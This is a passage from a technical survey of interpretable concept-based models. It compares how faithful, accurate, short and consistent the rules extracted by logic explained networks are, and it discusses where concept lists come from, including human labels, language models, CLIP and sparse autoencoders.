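| entropy-based | L1 | relevance is visible per class, but x₃ scores about 0.99 for y |
| entropy-based | entropy | unneeded concepts shrink towards 0, and the rules are correct |

The second and third rows support the choice of entropy, since y does not depend on x₃. But the test is very small, and Barbiero and colleagues state the temperature (0.3) only for the third network. A higher temperature alone would have pushed the second network's score for x₃ towards 1.

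They also describe the unneeded concepts as uncorrelated with the class, but x₃ has a correlation of −1/3 with y over the eight rows, because y is false in both rows where x₃ is true. A network could use x₃ to help predict y, but it doesn't need to once it has x₁ and x₂. The entropy penalty thus removed a redundant concept, which is harder than removing an irrelevant one.

### Two concepts that would serve equally well

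Redundancy is common in the bird data, where a black belly often goes with a black breast. If these two concepts had the same value in every training photograph, the network would give the same answers whether it put all the weight on one of them, with norms of 3 and 0, or split it evenly, with norms of 1.5 and 1.5.

An L1 penalty is the same for both solutions, since the norms add up to 3 in each. The entropy at τ = 1 is 0.19 for the first and 0.69 for the second, so the entropy penalty favours a single concept. The data do not determine which concept that is. Minimising the entropy widens any small difference between the two norms, so the random starting weights may determine which concept the network selects.

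The resulting rule is shorter but easy to misread. If it mentions only the breast, this network relies on the breast, but belly colour may be just as good a guide to the species, and a second training run could produce a rule about the belly. The choice also affects interventions, because correcting the belly score would hardly change the prediction of a network that relies on the breast. If the two concepts differ in a few birds, the two networks will give different predictions for those birds.

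The four concepts in the small experiment include no exact duplicates, so the evidence on this point is indirect. For the black-footed albatross, the entropy-based network gave a rule with six concepts:

bill about as long as the head ∧ solid wing pattern ∧ ¬grey upper tail ∧ ¬white belly ∧ ¬rounded wings ∧ ¬black bill.

This rule omits the hooked seabird bill, which appears in the rules from a ψ network, a μ network and a Bayesian rule list, a method that assembles rules from frequent combinations of concepts. Evidently, several sets of concepts can identify the same species. Barbiero and colleagues also report that the bird rules often used different concepts when they trained the network on different parts of the data, with a consistency score of only 36 percent. Possible causes include duplicate concepts and differences in the training data. A user who needs stable rules could merge duplicate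 concepts before training.

### Selecting among concepts learned from graphs

So far, people have supplied the concepts the network selects from. Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, apply the entropy-based layer to concepts that a network forms itself. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it with information from the node's neighbours. A softmax turns the numbers into scores, and rounding the scores gives each node a code. For example, (−1.2, 2.3) becomes (0.03, 0.97) and then (0, 1), while (2.2, 1.8) becomes (0.60, 0.40) and then (1, 0).

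Nodes with the same code form one concept. Ten numbers per node allow up to 1,024 codes, so the user sets only an upper limit on the number of concepts. To find out what a concept means, a person looks at typical nodes from its group and their neighbours.

This method often produces many concepts, some of which look redundant, and the rules show which matter for each class. Strictly speaking, the layer selects positions in the code, and a person interprets each combination of positions as a concept. The resulting rules had fewer than three terms.

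One test graph is a random network with 80 small "houses" attached, each made of five nodes. The rule for the middle nodes of a house joins two concepts with OR: a middle node on the same side as the edge that attaches the house to the network, and a middle node on the far side. The concepts mean nearly the same thing, but each node has only one code, so neither concept covers all the middle nodes. The rule needs both, unlike a rule about black bellies and black breasts.

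*Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning* (Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used concepts specified by people to explain graph networks that imitate algorithms. One algorithm colours a graph so that neighbours have different colours. Its seven concepts are whether a node already has a colour, whether it has priority, and whether each of five colours appears among its neighbours. An uncoloured node with priority takes the third colour if its neighbours have the first two but not the third, so the fourth and fifth don't matter. To keep the rules short, the paper used an L1 penalty and removed concepts with less than half the largest norm. The other two algorithms had only two or three concepts and didn't need the penalty.

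A graph method can also use the layer without its selection mechanism. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* switches off the weighting of concepts and the entropy penalty, and keeps only the rule extraction. The researchers instead limit the number of concepts in advance, trying two, four, six and eight and choosing the smallest number that works well. For a dataset of graphs containing houses, grids and wheels, they chose six. The extracted rule for one class still had nine AND clauses, each of which implicitly involves all six concepts. Using only two concepts would have shortened the rule but made the concepts harder to name. With two concepts, on average only 42 percent of the graph pieces grouped under a concept had the group's most common shape, compared with 84 percent with six.

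## Whether the rule matches the network

A rule extracted from a network is a classifier in its own right, and it can disagree with the network it is meant to explain. Ciravegna and colleagues and Barbiero and colleagues check for this on examples held back from training. Their main scores are:

- *model accuracy*, how often the network's answer is right
- *rule accuracy*, how well the rule's answers match the true class
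- *fidelity*, how often the rule and the network give the same answer
- *complexity*, the number of terms in the rule in disjunctive normal form, where every mention of a concept counts as one term, with or without NOT
- *consistency*, how often the same concepts recur in rules from different training runs.

*Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* defines fidelity as an average over N examples:

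fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ [rule(xᵢ) = network(xᵢ)],

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The true class does not appear in the formula. *CFIRE* (2025), a method that builds rules for black-box classifiers, follows the same principle, so its rules describe the class that the black box predicts, whatever the true class is.

### Accurate rules and faithful rules

A rule can be accurate but unfaithful to the network. Suppose 100 test birds include 50 dune starlings, and the network wrongly accepts 20 ravens that have black wings and hooked bills. It is right about the other 80 birds. The extraction procedure leaves out the AND term that covers the ravens, because including it would make the rule less accurate. If the rule misclassifies four of those 80 birds and no others, it is 96 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for the network. But the rule and the network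 disagree about 24 birds, the 20 ravens and these four, so fidelity is 76 percent. Someone who read the rule would wrongly conclude that the network rejects these ravens.

A rule can also be faithful to the network but wrong about the pictures. The network from the first section classifies a picture as a wolf exactly when it contains snow and a tree. If 30 of 100 test pictures show huskies in snowy woods and the network is right about the rest, the rule "snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf" reproduces all 100 of the network's answers. The rule then has 100 percent fidelity but 70 percent accuracy, and reading it reveals the network's mistake of identifying wolves by snow and trees.

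In a yes-or-no task, the rule and the network disagree when one is right and the other wrong. With error rates e_r for the rule and e_n for the network, this gives

1 − (e_r + e_n) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |e_r − e_n|.

If the rule and the network are each wrong on 10 percent of examples, they can agree on anywhere from 80 to 100 percent of them, so fidelity has to be measured separately from accuracy.

A rule can also have high fidelity but reveal very little about the network. If a network predicts recovery for 90 percent of patients, the rule "every patient recovers" has 90 percent fidelity. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a sanity check for a related kind of explanation, whose concepts come from the network without human labels. A faithfulness measure should give lower scores to explanations built from random concepts, and earlier measures fail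 this test. The fidelity figures below have no such baseline.

### The tasks and the competing methods

Both papers use the CUB birds and three other tasks.

The intensive-care task uses MIMIC-II, a database of 32,536 patients from one hospital. The network uses 90 features to predict whether a patient will recover or die within 28 days of admission. The researchers turned measurements into yes-or-no categories, such as five levels of blood pressure.

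The democracy task uses V-Dem data on political systems from 1789 to 2020. One network maps 483 detailed indicators, such as bans on political parties, to 82 broader indices, such as freedom of expression. A second network uses the indices to predict whether a country is an electoral democracy, and the rules describe this second network.

The digit task from the previous section is to tell even digits from odd ones using ten digit concepts. Anyone can check the rule for this task by arithmetic.

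Barbiero and colleagues compared their networks with decision trees and Bayesian rule lists. A rule list checks its conditions in order and gives the answer attached to the first one that holds. Both methods predict by applying their rules, so their fidelity is 100 percent by definition. To keep the trees' rules short, Barbiero and colleagues limited the trees to five levels on the yes-or-no tasks. They tuned their own networks on held-out data but ran the rule lists with default settings because tuning would have taken too long, which may have put the lists at a disadvantage.

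### Intensive care

In this table and the two below, the entropy-based results come from Barbiero and colleagues and the other LEN results from Ciravegna and colleagues. All columns except length are percentages.

| Method | Model accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Length in terms | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77.5 | 69.2 | 100 | 66.6 | 40 |
| Rule list | 76.4 | 70.6 | 100 | 57.7 | 30 |
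| ψ network | 77.2 | 49.5 | 51.6 | 20.6 | 28 |
| μ network | 80.0 | 71.8 | 88.4 | 15.8 | 71 |
| ReLU network | 80.1 | 70.3 | 75.6 | 39.5 | 54 |
| Entropy-based | 79.1 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 3.5 | 29 |

The ψ network's rules agree with the network about half the time, as random guessing would. One rule predicts death for any patient with a stroke, a high severity score or a normal blood urea level, although normal urea is usually a good sign. Of the four LENs, the μ network has the most faithful rules, and they are about a quarter as long as the trees'. The entropy-based rules are by far the shortest, but their predictions differ from their network's for one patient in five.

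The two accuracy columns use different scales. A decision tree and its rule make identical predictions, yet the tree scores 77.5 percent in one column and 69.2 in the other, probably because Barbiero and colleagues compute rule accuracy as an average of F1 scores, one per class. The μ network's drop from 80.0 to 71.8 is no larger than the tree's, so it does not show that the rule classifies worse than the network.

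The μ network's figures may contain a copying error. Ciravegna and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the LENs imitated a black box on the same patients. The μ network's rule accuracy, length, fidelity and consistency are identical to the last digit in both experiments, although the sample rules differ.

### Democracies and digits

| Method | Model accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Length in terms | Consistency |
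| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 85.6 | 85.5 | 100 | 30.2 | 72 |
| Rule list | 91.2 | 91.2 | 100 | 145.7 | 73 |
| ψ network | 89.8 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 5.4 | 38 |
| μ network | 90.4 | 88.2 | 94.7 | 9.1 | 42 |
| ReLU network | 92.1 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 18.4 | 65 |
| Entropy-based | 94.5 | 89.9 | 90.9 | 3.1 | 46 |

On the democracy task, the two accuracy scores are nearly equal for trees and rule lists, so comparing the scores is safer. The entropy-based network is about 3 points more accurate than the rule list, but its rule is about 1 point less accurate than the list, so someone who applies the rule by hand loses the network's advantage. However, the rule has only about three terms, while the list averages 146.

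The length score penalizes rule lists. Each condition in a list applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so rewriting the list as an OR of ANDs adds the negation of every earlier condition to each later one. This probably explains much of the rule lists' average of 1,352 terms on the digit task, compared with between 48 and 97 for the other methods' rules.

All the methods classify the digits with at least 99.7 percent accuracy. The rules of the μ, ReLU and entropy-based networks have a fidelity of at least 99.6 percent, but those of the ψ network reach only 66 percent. One ψ rule for "even" contains a conjunction that is true only if the picture is a zero, three, four, six and nine at once.

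### Birds

| Method | Model accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Length in terms | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 81.6 | 89.4 | 100 | 45.9 | 21 |
| Rule list | 90.8 | 96.0 | 100 | 8.9 | 43 |
| ψ network | 91.9 | 76.1 | 77.3 | 16.0 | 41 |
| μ network | 92.2 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 14.7 | 77 |
| ReLU network | 92.3 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 60.6 | 44 |
| Entropy-based | 93.0 | 95.2 | 99.9 | 3.7 | 36 |

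The rule lists again have the most accurate rules, and these are shorter than those of every LEN except the entropy-based one. But training and extraction took about three days for the rule list, compared with three minutes for the entropy-based network and eight seconds for the tree.

The model accuracies are not comparable with the much lower 80 percent that Koh and colleagues reached on the same birds with joint training. Barbiero and colleagues used a small ten-layer image network without pretraining, which reached 93.1 percent when it predicted species straight from the pixels. The larger, pretrained standard model of Koh and colleagues reached 82.5 percent. The smaller network is unlikely to have learned so much more from the same photographs.

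The test procedure may be responsible. Both papers divide the data into five parts and test on each in turn, but neither describes excluding the test photographs from the image network's training. If the network did train on them, its predictions on them would be too good. The voted concept labels also make the task easier. Comparisons within the table are more reliable because every method starts from the same kind of predicted concepts.

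### Where the disagreements come from

Ciravegna and colleagues write that with a network designed to be interpretable, "the extracted explanations will perfectly match the classifier predictions", but the fidelity they report ranges from 52 to 99.9 percent. The statement is true of models that compute their answers with the rule itself, which a later section covers. A LEN computes its answer with the network and extracts the rule afterwards, and each step of the extraction can make the rule disagree with the network.

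The first possible cause is rounding, which can matter for birds and digits because their concept scores come from an image network. It is an unlikely cause on the intensive-care task, where the researchers had already turned the inputs into yes-or-no categories. The ψ network is an exception because its extraction procedure also rounds the output of every hidden neuron.

A rule can also fail to match its network because it omits concepts that the network still uses. This can happen with the entropy-based and ReLU networks but not with the μ network. The intensive-care results fit this account, with fidelities of 88 percent for the μ network, 79 percent for the entropy-based network and 76 percent for the ReLU network. The bird results fit it less well, since fidelity there is higher for the entropy-based network than for the μ network.

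That leaves two explanations for most of the μ network's 12 percent disagreement on intensive care. The extraction procedure may leave out rare rows of the truth table, or test patients may have combinations of concepts that never occurred in the data used for extraction, where the rule is false by default. Sixteen yes-or-no concepts have 65,536 possible combinations, more than the 40,426 admissions in the database.

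Some disagreements are visible in the rules themselves. For intensive care, the entropy-based network gave one rule for each outcome:

recover ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬malignancy

not recover ↔ malignancy ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal intravenous intake on day 1).

An old patient with none of the three conditions and an abnormal intake satisfies both rules, while a young stroke patient without a malignancy satisfies neither. The network predicts one outcome for each patient, so in each case at least one rule must fail to match the network's prediction.

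#### Choosing which rows to keep

The choice of rows is the easiest of these causes to change. *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* points out that one standard version of the procedure ranks the ANDs by their individual accuracy, which favours ANDs that cover many cases over ones that are rarely wrong.

Suppose half of 1,000 files are malware. An AND that covers 400 malicious and 150 harmless files classifies 400 + 350 = 750 files correctly, so its accuracy is 75 percent. An AND that covers 100 malicious files and no harmless ones ranks lower, with an accuracy of 60 percent. But five ANDs of the second kind could together cover all the malware without a false alarm, while any rule that includes the first AND produces at least 150 false alarms.

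The malware paper therefore selects ANDs by precision, the share of malicious files among those each AND covers. The search starts with the network's precision as the threshold, then lowers and raises it in small steps for as long as the rule's accuracy improves. According to the paper, the resulting rules are more faithful to the network than standard ones. However, the search maximises accuracy against the true labels, whereas a procedure aimed at fidelity would measure agreement with the network at this step.

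Keeping every row can make a rule unnecessarily long. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which extracts rules from patterns of activity inside a network, first joins all observed patterns with OR. The resulting formula may include many conditions that hardly matter for the classification, so the method then fits a decision tree to obtain a shorter one.

### Different runs, different rules

Even a perfectly faithful rule describes only one trained network. Consistency measures how stable the rules are across training runs. PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanation metrics*, part of the documentation for the LEN software, defines it as the average frequency of the concepts in a list of rules. If "stroke" appears in all five rules from five training runs, "high age" in three and "atrial fibrillation" in one, their frequencies are 100, 60 and 20 percent, so consistency is 60 percent.

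With five runs, the lowest possible score is 20 percent, because a concept has to appear in at least one rule to count. The entropy-based network is close to that minimum, with 29 percent on intensive care and 36 percent on birds. The μ network scores much higher, with 71 and 77 percent, and the ReLU network is in between. All three score 100 percent on the digits.

A high score does not mean that the rules agree, because it counts only whether a concept appears. For the intensive-care data, Ciravegna and colleagues print two rules from μ networks, one trained on the recorded outcomes and the other on a black box's predictions:

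death ↔ stroke ∧ high age ∧ ¬atrial fibrillation

death ↔ atrial fibrillation ∧ stroke ∧ ¬high severity score ∧ ¬normal weight.

Both rules mention atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but the first predicts death only for patients without it and the second only for patients with it. The networks' different targets may partly explain the contradiction, but a doctor who saw only one rule could still draw the wrong conclusion about what matters for such predictions.

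It is safer to say that a rule explains this network's answers than that it explains the class. A concept that plays the same role across many runs is better evidence of a stable pattern in the data, though that pattern may still not be causal.

### Using rules to detect altered photographs

Ciravegna and colleagues also tested whether the bird rules can protect an image classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. They trained a network to predict both the species and the attributes of a bird, then rejected photographs whose predicted species and attributes violated the LEN rules. For example, if an altered photograph makes the network answer "crow" while it still detects a yellow belly, the two predictions can violate a rule for crows, and the photograph is then rejected.

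The rules substantially raised accuracy under attack when rejections were counted as part of the defence. The ReLU network's rules helped most, probably because they were more detailed, but they also took more computation. The attack targeted only the species predictions, so the experiment did not test the defence against an attacker who also altered the attributes to satisfy the rules.

### How many concepts people can use

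A rule's length can overstate how much of it a reader needs in order to understand a single decision. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) note in *Interpretable DNFs* that one true AND is enough to explain a yes. The entropy-based rule for "even" has 50 terms, but the AND for any one digit has ten.

Explaining a no can take more concepts than explaining a yes. For the rule (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) ∨ (e ∧ f), two true concepts from the same AND explain a yes, but a no requires one false concept from each AND, such as ¬a ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬e. With ten such pairs, a no would require ten concepts, while a yes would still require two. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a rule as interpretable only if both the rule and its negation can be written with short ANDs.

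In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Participants looked at pictures of scenes, marked which concepts were present and guessed which of four classes a model had predicted. The explanations were weighted sums of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the interface calculated the scores from the concepts participants marked. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

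| Explanation | Median time per picture | Present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The last column gives the accuracy of choosing the class with the highest score. Concepts gave little or no advantage over examples, especially given how widely results varied between participants. The errors came from participants who missed concepts or saw ones that were not there. The explanations were not at fault, because the researchers used only pictures for which the explanation, applied to the true concepts, gave the same answer as the model.

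When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82 percent of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32. But recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, so people may prefer longer explanations than they can use well.

The study did not test logical rules, though Ramaswamy and colleagues mention earlier work by Lage and colleagues (2019) on how complexity affects people's understanding of decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Missing a concept could matter more in a rule than in a weighted sum, where one omission may change the total only slightly. An AND fails if a reader misses any concept it requires. If a reader recognizes each concept 72 percent of the time when it is present, and errors are independent, they would find all three concepts of a three-part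 AND in only 37 percent of the pictures that contain them.

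## Where concepts come from and what they leave out

A rule can be short and faithful to its network and still fail because the concept set lacks a concept the rule needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". If the label predictor receives only the other concepts, training cannot make up for the missing one.

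A concept set is *complete* if the input adds nothing about the answer for someone who already knows the concepts. With X for the input, C for the true concept values and Y for the answer, the condition is

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C) ≈ 0.

H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label once the concepts are known, and H(Y | X, C) is the uncertainty once the input is known too. Suppose a collection of photographs has equal numbers of lizards, which are reptiles, and salamanders, which are not, and the only concepts are "four legs" and "long tail". Every animal has both, so H(Y | C) is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The photographs show the scales clearly, so H(Y | X, C) is 0. The concepts lack 0.69 nats of information, and the best possible label predictor using only these concepts is right half the time. Adding the concept "scales" reduces this difference to 0. Adding "basking in the sun" instead, which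 is true of 80 percent of the lizards and 20 percent of the salamanders, reduces it to 0.50 and allows 80 percent accuracy.

Whether a list of concepts is complete also depends on the images. If every photograph were too blurred to show scales, "four legs" and "long tail" would count as a complete list, because the photographs would contain no other useful information, even though half the answers would still be wrong.

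One way to check whether a concept set is complete is to give the label predictor all the true concept values and measure the remaining error. Shin and colleagues found none on bird images, whose voted labels are nearly complete by construction, but a good deal on skin images. The bird dataset, the field's favourite, is therefore a poor guide to how complete concept sets usually are. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incompleteness the normal case, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

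### Removing concepts from the bird data

Espinosa Zarlenga measured the effect by training models on fewer of the bird concepts. With 22 concepts, an independently trained model identified the species in 47.6 percent of photographs. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3 percent. Both models predicted the 22 concepts about equally well, so the difference must come from information the concepts lack. The extra units are a side channel, one of the remedies the next section covers.

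The number of concepts is a poor guide to completeness. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, enough in principle to give each of the 200 species its own, and 22 concepts have more than four million. But real species share many attributes, so most combinations never occur, and some that do occur belong to several species.

Independent models lost more accuracy than joint ones as the concept list got shorter. Joint training lets the units for the remaining concepts carry some of the missing information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, saw signs of this in a small task with three concepts when they supplied only two. With a low weight on the concept loss, the model appeared to pass on more information than the two concepts contained. Because a joint model can hide gaps in this way, an independent model is better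 for checking whether a list is complete.

### Lists from experts

In the traditional procedure, which Koh and colleagues used for their knee model, specialists name the features they use to make the decision and record each one for each image. The concept encoder then learns to predict them. The concepts have an agreed meaning before any network is involved, and a person has looked at the images. But the labeling work grows with the number of images times the number of concepts, and the bird dataset took almost 3.7 million labels. Adding a missing concept later means going through all the photographs again.

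### Lists from a language model

A *label-free* concept bottleneck model needs neither an expert nor hand-made concept labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe how such models work:

1. A language model receives the names of the classes and lists features that would help to recognise each one.
2. A filter removes unsuitable answers.
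3. CLIP, the model that matches images with text, turns every training image and every concept name into a vector. The similarity of the two vectors is the concept's target score for that image.
4. A linear layer on top of an image network learns to reproduce the target scores.
5. A linear label predictor, trained to use few concepts, computes the answer from them.

The similarity in step 3 is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If an image has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a concept with the vector (0.8, 0.6) gets a score of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and one with the vector (1, 0) gets 0.6.

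Such a score measures how well a phrase suits the whole picture, not whether the feature is there. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) report that a model that relies on CLIP detects "orange streaks" on a belted kingfisher that has none. They suspect that CLIP compares the whole image with the whole text without tying the phrase to a region.

*Language in a Bottle*, another method from 2023, omits step 4 and applies the label predictor directly to CLIP's similarities. It also selects concepts from the language model's proposals, favouring those that distinguish the classes and differ from one another. Because it has no concept encoder of its own, it must run CLIP for every prediction.

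A language model given only the class names can also propose features that no image could show. In the lists for a dataset of skin lesion images, De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report". CLIP still scores these phrases, and the label predictor can give them a weight.

#### How good the machine-made labels are

Debole and colleagues compared machine-made labels with the labels supplied with three datasets. They used each dataset's own concept names, so a bad list of concepts could not cause errors. CLIP labelled the images by similarity. The object detector Grounding DINO searched for each concept, and LLaVA, a small language model that accepts images, answered a yes-or-no question. The table gives average precision, the share of reported concepts that are really present, followed by average recall, the share of present concepts that the model reports.

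| Labelling model | Synthetic shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels are worst for the easiest concepts, such as the colour of an object in a computer-generated scene. Debole and colleagues think the labelling models had seen few synthetic images in training. They tested small models to keep costs down, and current ones would probably do much better on these scenes.

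The bad labels hardly affected performance on some tasks. When the task was to decide whether a scene contained a red pill, the label-free model, which learned from CLIP's scores, had an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for a model with the true labels. On the faces, where the task was to predict gender, the label-free model scored 0.99 and the model with human labels scored 0.95, so a developer who checked only task accuracy would have preferred the model with the worse concepts.

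Grounding DINO's high score on birds comes from the VLG-CBM method, which in its original form looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. If Debole and colleagues kept that restriction, the detector had a large advantage, because the labels it was scored against were also set by species.

If "hooked bill" can be positive only in pictures of albatrosses, learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the class. With this restriction, De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words, and the model still came close to the unconstrained network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. When the detector checked every concept in every image, accuracy fell for both random words and real concepts. This fairer procedure would take about 300 GPU-days on ImageNet.

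### Concepts found inside a trained network

Lists written in advance may contain concepts that the images cannot teach and omit ones that matter. The alternative is to start from what a trained network has already learned. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites another network's activations a as a longer list h in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs a from it:

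h = ReLU(W_E(a − b_D) + b_E)
â = W_D h + b_D.

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most entries of h inactive. Each entry adds its own direction to the reconstruction and ideally responds to one recognisable feature, such as a striped breast.

The entries have no names at this stage. Discover-then-Name, a method from 2024, trains the autoencoder on CLIP's image features. It then names each entry with the word from a large vocabulary whose CLIP vector is closest to the entry's direction. This takes little effort, but it works only with CLIP, and an entry gets a name even if no word in the vocabulary fits.

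De Santis and colleagues treat a name as a guess that needs testing. Their method, which MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) presented to a wider public in March, works with any image classifier:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations and remove entries that are almost never active.
2. For each remaining entry, show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the second group look similar to the first, which forces a more specific description.
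3. Have GPT-4.1 name the feature without using a class name, and merge names that mean nearly the same thing.
4. Have it mark the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, in batches of 25.
5. Train a new concept layer on these labels, and then a label predictor that uses few concepts.

The autoencoder only proposes concepts and selects images for labelling, and is not part of the finished model. If GPT-4.1 wrongly names an autoencoder entry "striped breast", the new layer still learns from the images that GPT-4.1 labels as showing a striped breast, so the resulting unit matches its name even though it no longer matches the original entry.

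The table compares methods when five concepts, on average, account for 95 percent of a decision:

| Method | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every image checked | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

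Discover-then-Name trails the unconstrained networks partly because it relies on CLIP, whereas the networks for birds and skin lesions had been trained on those kinds of image. The concept layer of De Santis and colleagues agreed well with its test labels. However, GPT-4.1 wrote both the training and test labels, so the agreement shows that the concepts can be learned but not that the labels are correct.

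Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet. On the skin images, a few names described the skin around a mole, probably because GPT-4.1 gave too much weight to the highlighting.

A user may also want concepts that the network never learned. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a hybrid called CB-SAE, which its researchers developed with colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, in 2026. It scores each entry of a sparse autoencoder on how interpretable it is and how reliably changing it steers the output. It then discards the weak entries and replaces them with a concept bottleneck for concepts the user names. Training aims to restore the quality lost by discarding entries, match the user's concepts and make the output easier to steer.

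*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses no list of concepts. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, a program deletes the names of classes and wider groups, and a text classifier predicts the class from what remains. The researchers then find the concepts by deleting a phrase from a caption and measuring how far the class score falls. They call the design leakage-free because the classifier never receives image features. However, a captioner that recognises a crow could describe what crows usually look like instead of what the picture shows, and deleting the word "crow" would not prevent this. The text classifier is also a large network, so the step from concepts to answer is harder to interpret than a linear layer.

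### Whether the names do any work

When Debole and colleagues limited Language in a Bottle to the 112 standard bird concepts, its F1 score was 0.27. The method's published accuracy on the same dataset is 81 percent, with lists that can contain thousands of concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that a long list preserves more information about the image whether or not its concepts are meaningful.

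The algebra supports them. Suppose an image has a feature vector z of d numbers, and each of R concepts has a vector of the same length. Stacking the concept vectors into a matrix C gives all the scores at once:

s = Cz.

If there are at least d concepts and their vectors point in enough different directions, a linear layer can undo this step. There is then a matrix C⁺ with C⁺s = z, so any linear classifier W on the original features has an exact copy on the concept scores:

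Wz = (WC⁺)s.

Random vectors almost always point in enough different directions. Take an image with two features, z₁ and z₂, in which z₁ alone distinguishes crows from gulls. Let the concepts be "Tuesday", with the vector (1, 1), and "contract", with the vector (1, −2). Their scores are s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 2z₂, and

(2s₁ + s₂)/3 = z₁.

A label predictor with weights of 2/3 for "Tuesday" and 1/3 for "contract" therefore recognises crows perfectly. Its explanation would correctly list both concepts and their weights.

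Wang and Paschke state the general result that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using the features, a number of random concepts proportional to d is enough to keep them separable with high probability. Their own model needs more random concepts because it replaces the single concept layer with a decision tree. An upper node might separate animals from vehicles and a lower one cats from dogs, and each node has its own short list of concepts. The probability of a class is essentially the product of the probabilities along its path, so 0.9 for "animal" and 0.8 for "cat" give 0.72. Each of the m decision nodes needs its own random concepts, so the total number grows in proportion to m × d.

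They tested this with phrases drawn from a dictionary. CLIP's features had 512 numbers, and the trees had four decision nodes. The "real" concepts in the flat model come from Language in a Bottle:

| Task | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, real | Tree, random | Tree, real | Features alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
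| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% | 71.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the flat model does less than two points better with meaningful concepts than with sixty random phrases. The random phrases come this close even though there are far fewer than 512 of them, presumably because CLIP's features separate the ten classes so widely that even a rough projection keeps them apart. On the birds, using the right names adds 13 points.

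The tree depends more on its concept names than the flat model does, but it still reaches 76.5 percent accuracy with random phrases on a task where guessing would give 10 percent. This greater dependence comes mainly from having fewer concepts at each node. When Wang and Paschke gave every node as many random concepts as the whole flat model had, the tree and the flat model were about equally accurate. The tree makes some explanations more sensible. For one picture of a cat, the flat model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which the tree confines to its vehicle branch.

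#### CBM-Suite

Label-free models train a linear concept encoder instead of taking the scores directly from CLIP, but their two linear layers still collapse into one, so they fail for the same algebraic reason. Tapli and colleagues call this the "linearity problem" and found that such a model performed as well with terms from Roman law as with the random letters mentioned earlier.

Their framework, CBM-Suite, addresses this by putting a ReLU between two linear layers inside the concept encoder. The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so different images can end up with the same values, and no later matrix can separate them. The encoder has to keep the information it needs to predict the concept scores but can lose the rest. This lowers the accuracy of a model with meaningless concepts, but the model is still right more than half the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing, so its accuracy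 depends only partly on the concept names.

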